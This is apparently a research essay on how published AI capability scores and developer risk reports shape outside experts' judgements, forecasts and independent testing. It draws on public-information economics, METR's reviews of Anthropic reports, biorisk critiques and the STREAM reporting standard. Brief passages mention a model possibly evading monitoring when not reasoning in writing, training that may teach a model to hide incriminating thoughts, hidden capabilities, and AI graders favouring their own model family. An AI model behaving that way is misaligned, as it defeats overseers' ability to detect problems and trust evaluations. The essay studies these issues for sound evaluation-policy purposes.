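Many readers took Morris and Shin's paper as an argument against transparency, and The Economist headlined its coverage "It's not always good to talk". Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model supports transparency. More precise public information does harm only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as each person's private signal. That threshold applies when r is 3/4, the most favourable case for Morris and Shin, and it falls to about an eleventh when r is 5/8 or 7/8.

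Central banks spend far more on economic data than any single investor does, so Svensson thought it extremely unlikely that their information was that much noisier. He cited evidence that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. He also showed that people are better off with the public signal than without it whenever α > β(2r − 1), which always holds if the public signal is at least as precise as a private one.

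Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply under the same title, but pointed out that a public signal may still need to be quite precise to be useful when people care a great deal about matching each other. At r = 0.95, for instance, it must be at least 90% as precise as a private signal to be better than no public signal.

They also gave an example in which two people's private signals share an error, as might happen if everyone believed a flawed piece of conventional wisdom. A central bank has one source with the same error and another without it. Combining the two gives the bank a more precise estimate, but publishing that estimate can still do harm. If the first source has an error of variance 1 and r is 0.5, the expected loss is about 0.39 when the bank publishes the combined estimate and about 0.35 when it publishes only the clean source, which is half as precise. Svensson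 replied in a footnote that the bank's source would probably contain less of the shared error. If that error is half as large, publishing everything is better, with a loss of 0.20.

A capability test and the experts who read its scores can easily miss the same things. An analyst who has tried an AI model on short, tidy programming problems will tend to be wrong in the same direction as a benchmark made of such problems. That analyst might learn more from a rough result of a different kind, such as a small uplift study, than from a very precise benchmark score.

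Svensson's main objection is also weaker for AI risk than for central banking, at least on some questions. It applies fully to the question of what an AI model can do, because few outside experts have evidence anywhere near as good as a careful test. But an investigator who has followed ransomware gangs for years may know far more about how much harm criminals will do with the model than a puzzle score can show. Because of the inference gap, the score could then be less than an eighth as precise as the investigator's own judgement. Even so, Morris and Shin's result would apply only if such experts cared more about matching each other than about being right.

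Economists have continued to debate the result for central banks. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, find that the result becomes considerably stronger if the bank can also act directly on the economy.

### Laboratory tests of reliance on public signals

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, turned Morris and Shin's model into a game for 288 people, mostly students in Strasbourg. In each round, a computer drew a secret number for each pair of players. Each player received a private hint and both received a shared hint, all within 10 of the secret number. Depending on the version, players earned points for an answer close to the secret number, close to their partner's answer, or a mix of the two.

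| Coordination weight (r) | Predicted weight on the shared hint | Observed average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48–49% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 51–52% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 52–59% |
| 1 | 100% | 67–82% |

When players had no reason to match each other, they gave the two hints almost exactly equal weight, as they should have. When they had one, most groups favoured the shared hint, but by less than the theory predicts. At r = 0.25 and r = 0.5, they got no closer to the prediction with practice. Cornand and Heinemann think people reason only a step or two ahead about what their partner will do, and underestimate how much they can learn about the partner's beliefs from a shared hint.

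Cornand and Heinemann calculate that if people reason in this limited way, a more precise public signal always improves welfare in Morris and Shin's model. But even players with no reason to match each other's answers gave the shared hint about half the weight, so averaging the answers of a thousand-person panel would not reduce the error that comes from the hint.

*Crowding out effect and traders' overreliance on public information in financial markets* (Ruiz-Buforn, Alfarano and colleagues, 2018) reports a stronger effect in a laboratory market. Groups of usually 15 people had three minutes to trade an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 10. They could buy private hints about its value, and in some versions everyone also received a free public hint that was right 80% of the time. The researchers compared the market price with the price that would reflect all the hints in the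 market, and with the price implied by the public hint alone, which was 8 if the hint pointed to 10 and 2 if it pointed to 0.

Prices ended up closer to the second benchmark, even when the private hints were also right 80% of the time. In that version, the traders' combined hints were nearly always enough to reveal the asset's true value, but the price didn't reflect them. When the public hint was right only 70% of the time, less often than a private hint, prices followed the full set of hints more closely.

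In another version, everyone received the same free hint but didn't know it was the same. Prices reflected the available information much better, and the hint's excessive influence shrank or disappeared. The hint's content hadn't changed, so most of the distortion must have come from traders knowing that everyone else had seen it too.

Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues stress that they never paid traders to match each other. But traders can profit by guessing what others will pay, which gives them a similar motive. Experts answering a confidential survey have nothing to sell each other, so the market result may not apply to them.

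### Do AI experts want to match one another?

Some outside experts have practical reasons to agree. Two governments that want to respond jointly to a dangerous AI model need their advisers to reach compatible conclusions. A junior analyst may find it safer to be wrong along with everyone else than to be wrong alone. This pressure is likely to be strongest on questions about catastrophe, because there may be no outcome for years, and until then colleagues can only judge whether a forecast is reasonable by comparing it with others.

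Other experts, such as newsletter writers and academics, may get more attention for a surprising view than for repeating a developer's risk rating. Morris and Shin show that when people gain from being different, they give their private information too much weight and the public signal too little. A forecaster who is paid only for accuracy has no motive to conform or to stand out. The coordination weight therefore probably ranges from near zero in an anonymous survey to much higher among officials who have to agree on a policy.

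Estimates converged in SaferAI's workshop, but that doesn't prove the experts were trying to match each other. They may have been learning from each other instead.

Researchers could adapt the market experiment to test whether experts want to match one another. They would give every expert the same capability score and tell a random half that all the others had seen it. If that half moved their assessments further towards the score, the difference would show how much they were responding to the score being public. As in a test with random numbers, the researchers wouldn't need to know the true risk.

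### Forecasts that draw on METR's time horizons

Forecasters can also share an error without meeting, because they build on the same data. Several prominent forecasts of AI progress use METR's time horizons, including those of the AI Futures Project, a research group that regularly publishes estimates of when AI will reach certain milestones. One milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

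The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought these dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Their reasons included METR's switch to a larger set of tasks and its results for new models such as Claude Opus 4.6. They also revised some estimates of their own, so METR's figures may not explain the whole change.

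Other forecasters started from the same series. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, calculates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year. It presents this as a sign that artificial general intelligence may be about three years away, though it says growth will probably slow. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. The forecaster had extended METR's long-run trend to get a little under 20 hours, then raised the figure in case progress had sped up.

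An error in METR's series affects these forecasts differently. The 24-hour forecast predicts METR's own future measurements, so a quirk in the tasks would probably affect the forecast and the outcome alike. The AI Futures Project uses the series to predict what companies will do with their engineers, so the same quirk introduces an error into its forecast.

The size of that error depends on what METR got wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks time horizons are now 12 hours and the automated coder will arrive when they reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. That requires about 7.4 doublings. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR's newer estimate suggests, the milestone is about 2 years 8 months away. At the older estimate of 165 days, it is about 3 years 4 months away. If the 12-hour figure is 35% too high, the date moves by less than three months. Most of an error in the trend would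 therefore pass into the forecast of everyone who extrapolates this way, while an error in the latest score would matter much less.

Forecasts can also overlap in their methods. METR describes a forecasting model by its researcher Thomas Kwa as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa predicted on METR's site that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. If the two models produce similar forecasts, shared assumptions may explain some of the agreement, even if the models use different data.

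A reader who wants to combine such forecasts can estimate how many independent ones they amount to:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two forecasts' errors, and the forecasts are all about equally accurate. If ρ is 0.5, four forecasts are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of additional forecasts could bring the total above 2. Nobody has measured ρ for AI forecasts, and it will be hard to measure until some of the dates have passed. But a reader can at least look at which forecasts move when METR revises its figures.

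Readers can easily count the same evidence twice. The source list for *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an explainer from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has separate entries for METR's time horizons and the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Both belong there, but a listener who hears that METR's trend and the AI Futures Project's forecast agree has learned less than it seems, because the forecast is partly based on the trend.

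Forecasters who share the same data can still disagree. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland says he still expects the automated coder later than Kokotajlo does, partly because of "a pure vibes-level difference" over how far progress in coding agents will carry. Such intuitions may reflect experience that METR's series doesn't capture, and a panel needs some members who have them.

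The AI Futures Project has since come to rely less on METR. Its original model used METR's time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive. In August 2026 it added "more methods for forecasting coding automation", which draw on how much AI speeds up developers' work and on AI companies' revenue. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasts became only slightly earlier, and the forecasters felt somewhat more confident. Some extra confidence is reasonable, because a faulty task in METR's suite can't change a company's revenue. But the forecasters already knew their earlier answer when they chose and adjusted the new methods, so the agreement between the old and new forecasts is weaker confirmation than if people who had never seen that answer had reached a similar one.

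## Whether published scores replace independent testing or prompt it

Experts decide how much evidence to gather as well as how to use it. If a published score leads twenty researchers to cancel their own tests, a government that consults them gets one score in place of twenty separate tests. But a publisher can also make further testing easier by explaining its methods.

### A model of costly evidence

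A small model shows how crowding out could work. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers come from data on AI experts. Each expert wants an accurate estimate but has to pay for evidence. A published score has precision α and costs nothing to read. The expert then chooses β, the precision of their own evidence, to minimise

1/(α + β) + cβ

The first term is the variance of the expert's estimate after they combine the score with their own evidence. The second is the cost of that evidence, where c is the price of one unit of precision. An extra unit reduces the variance by about 1/(α + β)², so the expert keeps buying until this equals c, which happens when

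α + β = 1/√c

The expert's total precision therefore depends only on the price of evidence, c. Each unit of precision in the score replaces one unit of the expert's own, until the score's precision reaches 1/√c and the expert stops gathering evidence.

Suppose there are 20 experts and c is 0.01, so each wants a total precision of 10. Without a score, each gathers 10 units, and a government that pools their evidence has a precision of 200. If somebody publishes a score with a precision of 4, each expert gathers only 6 units, and the pool falls to 4 + 20 × 6, or 124. Each expert's estimate is exactly as accurate as before and takes 40% less work, so no individual expert has reason to suspect a problem.

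A slightly more precise score makes the pool worse, because each extra unit of published precision adds one unit to the pool and removes 20. If the score had a precision of 10, the government would have only the score to rely on. Above 10, more precise scores improve the pool again, but the score would need a precision of 200 to restore the pool to its starting level.

The figure of 124 also holds only if the government collects each expert's own evidence and counts the score once. If it instead averages their final answers, each of which gives the score a weight of 0.4, the average has a precision of only about 23.

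Publishers can offset crowding out by releasing their tasks, software and marking guide. If this cuts the price of evidence to 0.0025, each expert wants a total precision of 20.

| What the publisher releases | Price of evidence (c) | Each expert's own precision | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 10 | 200 |
| A score | 0.01 | 6 | 124 |
| A score and its methods | 0.0025 | 16 | 324 |
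| Methods only | 0.0025 | 20 | 400 |

Even if the methods cut the price by much less, a little under half, the pool would be as precise as it was before the score came out. However, experts who use the same methods also share their flaws. If the errors in the 20 experts' tests had a correlation of just 0.1 with each other, the 324 would fall to about 114, lower than the figure without the methods.

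Crowding out isn't always a loss. In the example with a score and no methods, the 20 experts' combined savings are worth 0.8 on the model's scale, while the variance of the pooled estimate rises by only about 0.003. Publication does net harm only if the government cares at least 260 times as much about the variance of the pooled estimate as each expert cares about the variance of their own. It might care that much when the question is whether a model could help somebody start an epidemic. It probably doesn't on a routine question, where the tests that experts skip would mostly have been wasted effort.

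The model assumes that experts can buy any amount of evidence at a constant price, that they know how precise the score is, that all errors are unrelated, and that experts care only about their own accuracy. It also assumes that the score and the experts' evidence concern the same quantity, which is often wrong for AI risk because of the inference gap. A hacking score can replace another hacking test, but it can't replace an investigator's knowledge of which gangs would use the AI. A high score may even make that knowledge more valuable, since there is little point in studying who would misuse an AI that can't hack.

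### Rising costs and fixed costs

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which people also want to match one another, as in Morris and Shin's game. Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, builds on a formula by Luca Colombo and Gianluca Femminis for the precision that each person buys:

own precision = 1/√c − α/(1 − r)

When the coordination weight r is zero, this model is the same as the one above. When r is 0.5, each unit of public precision displaces two units of private precision, so the 20 experts would gather 2 units each instead of 6, and the pool would fall to 44.

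The formula holds only when each additional piece of evidence takes the same effort to gather. In practice, the first evidence is usually easy to get and further evidence gets harder. A researcher can try out a model in an afternoon, but to learn much more she may have to build a cyber range. Ui proves that crowding out is weaker when the effort rises in this way, because experts who cut back drop the hardest evidence first. The remaining evidence is easy enough to be worth gathering even when a score is available.

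Suppose the effort needed for each additional unit of precision rises steadily from zero, reaching 0.01 at the tenth unit. Without a score, each expert still gathers 10 units. With a score of precision 4, each gathers about 7.5 units, compared with 6 when the effort per unit was constant, so the pool falls to about 155 instead of 124. The score also makes each expert's own estimate more accurate, which it didn't do in the constant case.

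Weaker crowding out doesn't necessarily make publication better for the experts. Colombo and Femminis found that more precise public information always leaves people better off overall if each further gain in the precision of their own evidence takes the same effort, because they save so much effort gathering evidence. Ui shows that this isn't always true when each gain takes more effort than the last, since people then save less and may still follow the public signal too closely. Both results measure welfare by individual errors and effort, not by the accuracy of a pooled estimate.

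*Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) assumes that the effort of gathering evidence is proportional to how much it reduces uncertainty, measured by entropy, rather than to its precision. Public information still displaces private information one for one if people have no wish to match each other. If they do, it displaces more, and they end up knowing less in total. Even so, publishing nothing is never the best policy in this model, because people who start out very uncertain put too much effort into finding things out for themselves.

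Fixed costs make crowding out much stronger. Suppose that each expert in the first example must spend 0.1 on equipment and staff before running any test. With the score, an expert who tests loses 0.26 in total (0.10 from error, 0.06 for evidence and 0.10 for the set-up), while one who relies on the score alone loses 0.25. All 20 therefore stop testing, and the pool falls from 200 to 4. Organisations that have already paid for their equipment have a reason to keep testing, so they should be harder to crowd out than a university group that is thinking of starting.

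### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an established evaluator, has repeatedly had to decide how far to rely on a developer's verdict. It published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered the same risk for Claude Opus 4.6. The third, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was about whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research in some dangerous field. Anthropic rated each risk as very low, and METR agreed each time.

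METR saw far more than the public did. For the first review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, sample data from behavioural tests of the model, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below an important autonomy threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant capability. It then wanted to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. For the second review, METR again received the unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions. For the third, it received the questions from an internal staff survey and summaries of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers.

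None of the reviews describes an estimate of risk that METR recorded before it read Anthropic's. The first two began on the day Anthropic shared a draft, and a few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts of the first report. METR had its own evidence from measuring these models' time horizons, but a time horizon isn't an estimate of catastrophic risk. In March it agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", Anthropic's phrase. This isn't evidence of anchoring, because a reviewer who has to accept or reject a claim will naturally repeat its wording. But it leaves no way to tell what rating METR would have given if it hadn't read Anthropic's first.

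In May, METR saw the same risk in Anthropic's survey and warned that its wording might "anchor employees" towards understating what the model could do.

### Why METR agreed with a conclusion it thought poorly supported

In the May review, METR accepted Anthropic's rating but called the evidence for it inadequate. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to remain informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether modest improvements to the model's tools could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.

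Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR thought such conversations could pressure employees to give a reassuring answer, though it saw no sign that this had happened. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no.

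METR also disputed the argument that connected the survey to the rating. It said AI could dramatically speed up AI research without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the research direction. It also said Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that AI would automate biology or cybersecurity later than AI research. METR thought Anthropic was probably right about this but did not investigate it in depth because it lacked expertise in those fields.

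With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of its own test results and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence for that claim, since the automation of a whole scientific field would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence about harms that one person could prepare in secret, and it isn't available to anyone deciding whether to release a model.

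In the May review, Anthropic's evidence did not completely crowd out independent testing. METR had tested the AI model itself and used the results to decide how far to trust Anthropic. Unlike the experts in the theoretical model, METR also didn't take the quality of Anthropic's evidence for granted. It gave the survey very little weight after examining it, and an expert who gives a source little weight has little reason to cut back on their own tests.

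However, the reviews don't show that Anthropic's reports prompted METR to run new tests. METR says it didn't measure the time horizons specifically for the reviews. During the first review, it considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems with its own examples of bad behaviour, but dropped the idea because the examples didn't closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. During the second, METR worried that Opus 4.6 could evade monitoring when the model wasn't reasoning in writing. METR based this concern on early results from Opus 4.5 because it hadn't yet tested Opus 4.6.

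METR ran no new tests, but its questions prompted Anthropic to look for new evidence and correct an error that other readers could not have detected. Anthropic first told METR that it had put only negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning during training. Such pressure may teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

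Each review also led Anthropic to change its report or plan changes. An earlier version of METR's first review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. After Anthropic revised the next report, METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues. Readers who see only the final documents may therefore overestimate how much Anthropic and METR agreed at first. Since March, METR has addressed this by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised reports, and METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original.

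We can't say how much testing METR would have done if Anthropic had published nothing. But researchers could study the effect on experts in general by adapting the laboratory market that Ruiz-Buforn and colleagues ran, where traders could buy private hints. They could give each expert a budget for test runs on a model and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. A random half would see a published score first. If that half bought fewer runs, the difference would directly measure how much the score crowded out testing. A third group could receive the publisher's methods as well as the score, to show whether releasing methods offsets that reduction.

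### Biology results that outsiders questioned

Analysts outside the companies have also challenged published biology results, mostly without running tests of their own. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined what eight AI companies had published about whether their models could help amateurs make biological weapons. Four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing on the subject. Anthropic had reported ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini.

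Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of these evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Models already scored close to the maximum on most of the public benchmarks. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because an amateur may still lack the manual skills or equipment.

Outsiders could say much less about the other evaluations. In one trial for Opus 4, Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some without it. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, which taken literally is a score of 125%. There may be a sensible explanation, but Anthropic hadn't published the marking guide or the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg concluded that they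 could do little more than trust the companies' accounts of what such tests showed.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed biology test could help the people it is meant to guard against. But a range of possible scores is hardly dangerous information. In the model's terms, these companies released a score without the methods that would make further testing easier. For example, no outsider could run Anthropic's trial on o4-mini, although Ho and Berg thought o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4.

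Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Opus 4. The evidence neither showed that the model was dangerous nor ruled it out, and Anthropic had described its decision as a precaution. They suggested that regular laboratory trials, perhaps every six months, would be much more informative than another benchmark.

According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four companies later acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and said they had responded with safeguards. The question for outsiders to test then became whether the safeguards work. The post found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence on this, while Google DeepMind had revealed almost nothing.

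A more recent critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, shows how much an outsider can learn from a model report and some arithmetic. It agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. But it notes that this conclusion relies heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

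The review also doubts that one automated test, designing RNA sequences, brought out the model's full ability. Anthropic allowed the model a million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes), worth about $50, while the people it was compared with had two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, but their own figures for researchers' pay, $150 to $250 an hour, imply 6 to 15 times, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They suggest that Anthropic show how the score changes as the model's token budget grows.

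The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders access to a near-final version to study other risks. The lack of outside tests doesn't necessarily show that published scores replaced them, because experts who can't get access to a model before release couldn't have run pre-release tests anyway. Even a flawed published score gives these experts information they would otherwise lack.

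### Limits on access, time and money

Publishing a score doesn't give outsiders the access they need to repeat or extend the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. External evaluators can usually send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes including its written reasoning, but can't examine its internal workings or retrain it. They often get little technical information and have days rather than weeks to work. For example, AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

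An evaluator without special access can still test the public version of a model. But that version's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and limits on user queries can leave the evaluator with too few runs for a reliable result. A low score from such a test may seem to independently confirm a developer's low score, even if both tests failed to draw out the capability.

Evaluators with better access, such as the ability to retrain a model or study its safety filters, could leak information that helps attackers or competitors, and the developer's staff have to spend time setting up and supervising their work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with methods that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated staff contact for evaluators. They admit that some of the more advanced technical protections aren't yet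 efficient enough for reliable use at scale.

They also recommend giving evaluators the developer's internal results and methods, which would help evaluators find blind spots. But evaluators who start from the developer's methods may repeat its mistakes. Making evidence easier to obtain has the same benefit and drawback in the model.

Some developers have already given more access than this. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the access included the models' raw written reasoning. Whether outsiders test the companies' most advanced internal systems probably depends much more on this kind of permission than on any score the companies have published.

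Even with good access, time limits what an outside review can achieve. METR's third review ran from March 6 to April 27 and didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had developed by then. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August. METR's agreement with the March rating is not evidence for or against the new one.

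### Who controls publication

An independent test adds to public knowledge only if the tester can publish the results. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's second and third reviews but didn't use it. The only change it obtained in either review was a vaguer description of one minor issue, to protect information about how it had trained Opus 4.6. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove confidential information but not block a review.

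A developer's power to veto reviews affects how readers should interpret the published ones, even if the developer never uses it. If it could quietly block critical reviews, the published ones may be a biased sample. Anthropic reduced this problem by allowing METR to say publicly that it was working on each review. Readers could then have noticed if a review never appeared, although they still wouldn't have known what was in it.

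SecureBio, which also assesses AI models, has set stricter terms. It controls the methods, analysis and writing of its public reports, and accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers see a report before publication so they can flag confidential business information for removal. An evaluator on these terms can publish a conclusion the developer dislikes, but it still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

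## What to report beside a score

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 58% on a virology test and that the developer rates the biological risk as moderate. An expert can't tell how much weight to give the score. The announcement doesn't indicate how large the error might be, and 58% could be a poor result or better than most virologists would manage.

Here is the same invented result with the details an expert needs:

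> With its safeguards off, the released version of our model answered an average of 58% of 100 virology troubleshooting questions correctly across all ten runs, which ranged from 55% to 61%. The 95% interval, which allows for the choice of questions, is 49% to 67%. Our testers gave the model web search and spent three weeks improving the prompts. Twelve virologists with web search averaged 41% on the same questions. With its safeguards on, the model scored 4%, or 33% after testers spent 80 hours trying to get round them. We rate the risk as moderate because even these testers could not raise the model's score to the virologists' average. Before testing, we told a government institute that we would rate the risk as high if testers reached that average with the safeguards on.

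| Addition | Error it exposes | What it tells the reader here |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty interval | Treating a noisy score as exact | The model's score on similar questions is probably between 49% and 67% |
| Human baseline | Misjudging what a percentage means | The model did better than the virologists |
| Test conditions and effort | Mistaking weak testing for a weak model | The testers tried fairly hard, but better tools might raise the score |
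| Results with and without safeguards | Mistaking refusal for inability | The model has the skill, and the safeguards hide most of it |
| All runs | Mistaking a lucky run for a typical one | 58% is the average, not the best result |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Moving the threshold after seeing the score | The model was 8 points short of a "high" rating |
| Reasoning from score to rating | Accepting a rating that the score doesn't support | The rating depends on the safeguards |

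The model beat the virologists by 17 points, though its 58% looks mediocre without that comparison. The rating depends much more on the 33% that the model scored under attack. An expert who expects criminals to spend far more than 80 hours attacking the safeguards could accept every number and still reject the rating. The statement also lacks an interval for the 33%. With 100 questions, the interval would be roughly 24% to 42%, so the developer can't be confident that the true figure is below its limit of 41%.

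### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A developer gets half a point for giving the minimum information on a criterion and a full point for also giving all or most of the rest. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can't properly scrutinise a model report unless it gets full marks on every criterion.

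The first three criteria help readers judge the inference gap. Developers should say what kind of attacker worries them and why the test measures a skill that attacker needs. They should also say which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the skill, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has it. Developers should also print a sample question with dangerous details blacked out. Readers then know what a test covers and can ask what the developer left untested. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran no chemical-risk evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

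Nine criteria concern how the developer built and marked the test. They cover the number of questions, the answer format, any changes to a published benchmark, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people marked the answers, the developer should report the markers' qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If an AI model marked them, the developer should report which model it was, its instructions, and whether anyone compared its marks with experts' marks. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders recognised answers from their own model family and marked them more generously, an error that an interval around the score wouldn't reveal.

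Three criteria cover how testers drew out the model's ability: which version they tested, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools and computing limits they used. SecureBio gave some of these details in a pre-release assessment. It stated which of two saved versions of the model it tested, how much reasoning it allowed, and that it used four question-and-answer benchmarks.

Another three criteria cover the results. Developers should give the average and often the best score, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under different conditions. The best score matters because one dangerous answer may be enough to help an attacker. A reader who also knows the average and the number of runs can judge how much of the best score was luck.

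A developer could get full marks on the uncertainty criterion for an interval that leaves out luck in the choice of questions, the source of error METR considers most important in its own tests. The standard's own example seems to leave it out. In that example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, which is about what the spread among the runs would produce by itself. In the virology example above, an interval based only on the runs would be about 57% to 59%, instead of 49% to 67%.

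Five criteria cover what a score is compared with. Developers that use a human baseline should report how many people took the test, their qualifications and scores, and what time, tools and incentives they had. Experts who are rushed or unmotivated do badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. If they compare each model only with earlier ones, small improvements can add up to a dangerous capability without any one of them looking alarming.

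The last five criteria connect the scores to the risk rating. Developers should explain how much each test contributed to their conclusion, what results would have changed it, and whether they told anyone this beforehand. They should also predict how the model might improve over the next three to six months, and say how long their staff had to consider the results before release. Finally, they should describe any serious disagreements. In one of the standard's examples, three of eight safety staff dispute the interpretation of the risk.

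A developer could get full marks for reporting its tests well even if the tests were poor or the model was dangerous. Because the grades cover only the tests in a report, a developer might also do well after leaving out an unwelcome test. McCaslin and colleagues don't penalise developers for leaving out details that are unsafe to publish if an independent body has seen them and the report includes that body's statement.

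STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks. Readers of an uplift study need other details, such as how long participants had to learn and which harmless substance or organism replaced the dangerous one. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists further issues for tests of AI agents, including the agent's reliability and how the testers set up its software and isolated environment.

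### How three model reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria they tallied, 8 were fully met by at least one developer for at least one test, and another 8 were partly met by at least one developer. No developer met the other 7, which included sample questions, full details of how testers drew out the model's ability, and the results that would have changed the conclusion.

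No single test came close to that combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for another set of biology questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores might conclude that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation to use the harder format when OpenAI released its report, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might not distinguish between strong models.

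Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than Gemini had, so that comparison overstates how well the model did against them. A human baseline is useful only if readers know that the people and the model took the same test.

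All three graders had helped write STREAM. Two of them graded most tests separately before all three discussed the results, and they let the companies object before publication. They still accept that others could reasonably disagree with some of their judgements. They also thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, so these grades may be too harsh for current reports.

### Results with and without safeguards

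Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that a score measured only with safeguards, or only without them, can mislead. The score without safeguards indicates what an attacker could do after bypassing them, or after stealing the model and removing them, while the score with safeguards indicates whether they work. A weak model may seem safe even if its safeguards are useless, and the developer may then rely on the same safeguards for a stronger model.

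The same researchers showed this with four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They first asked chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

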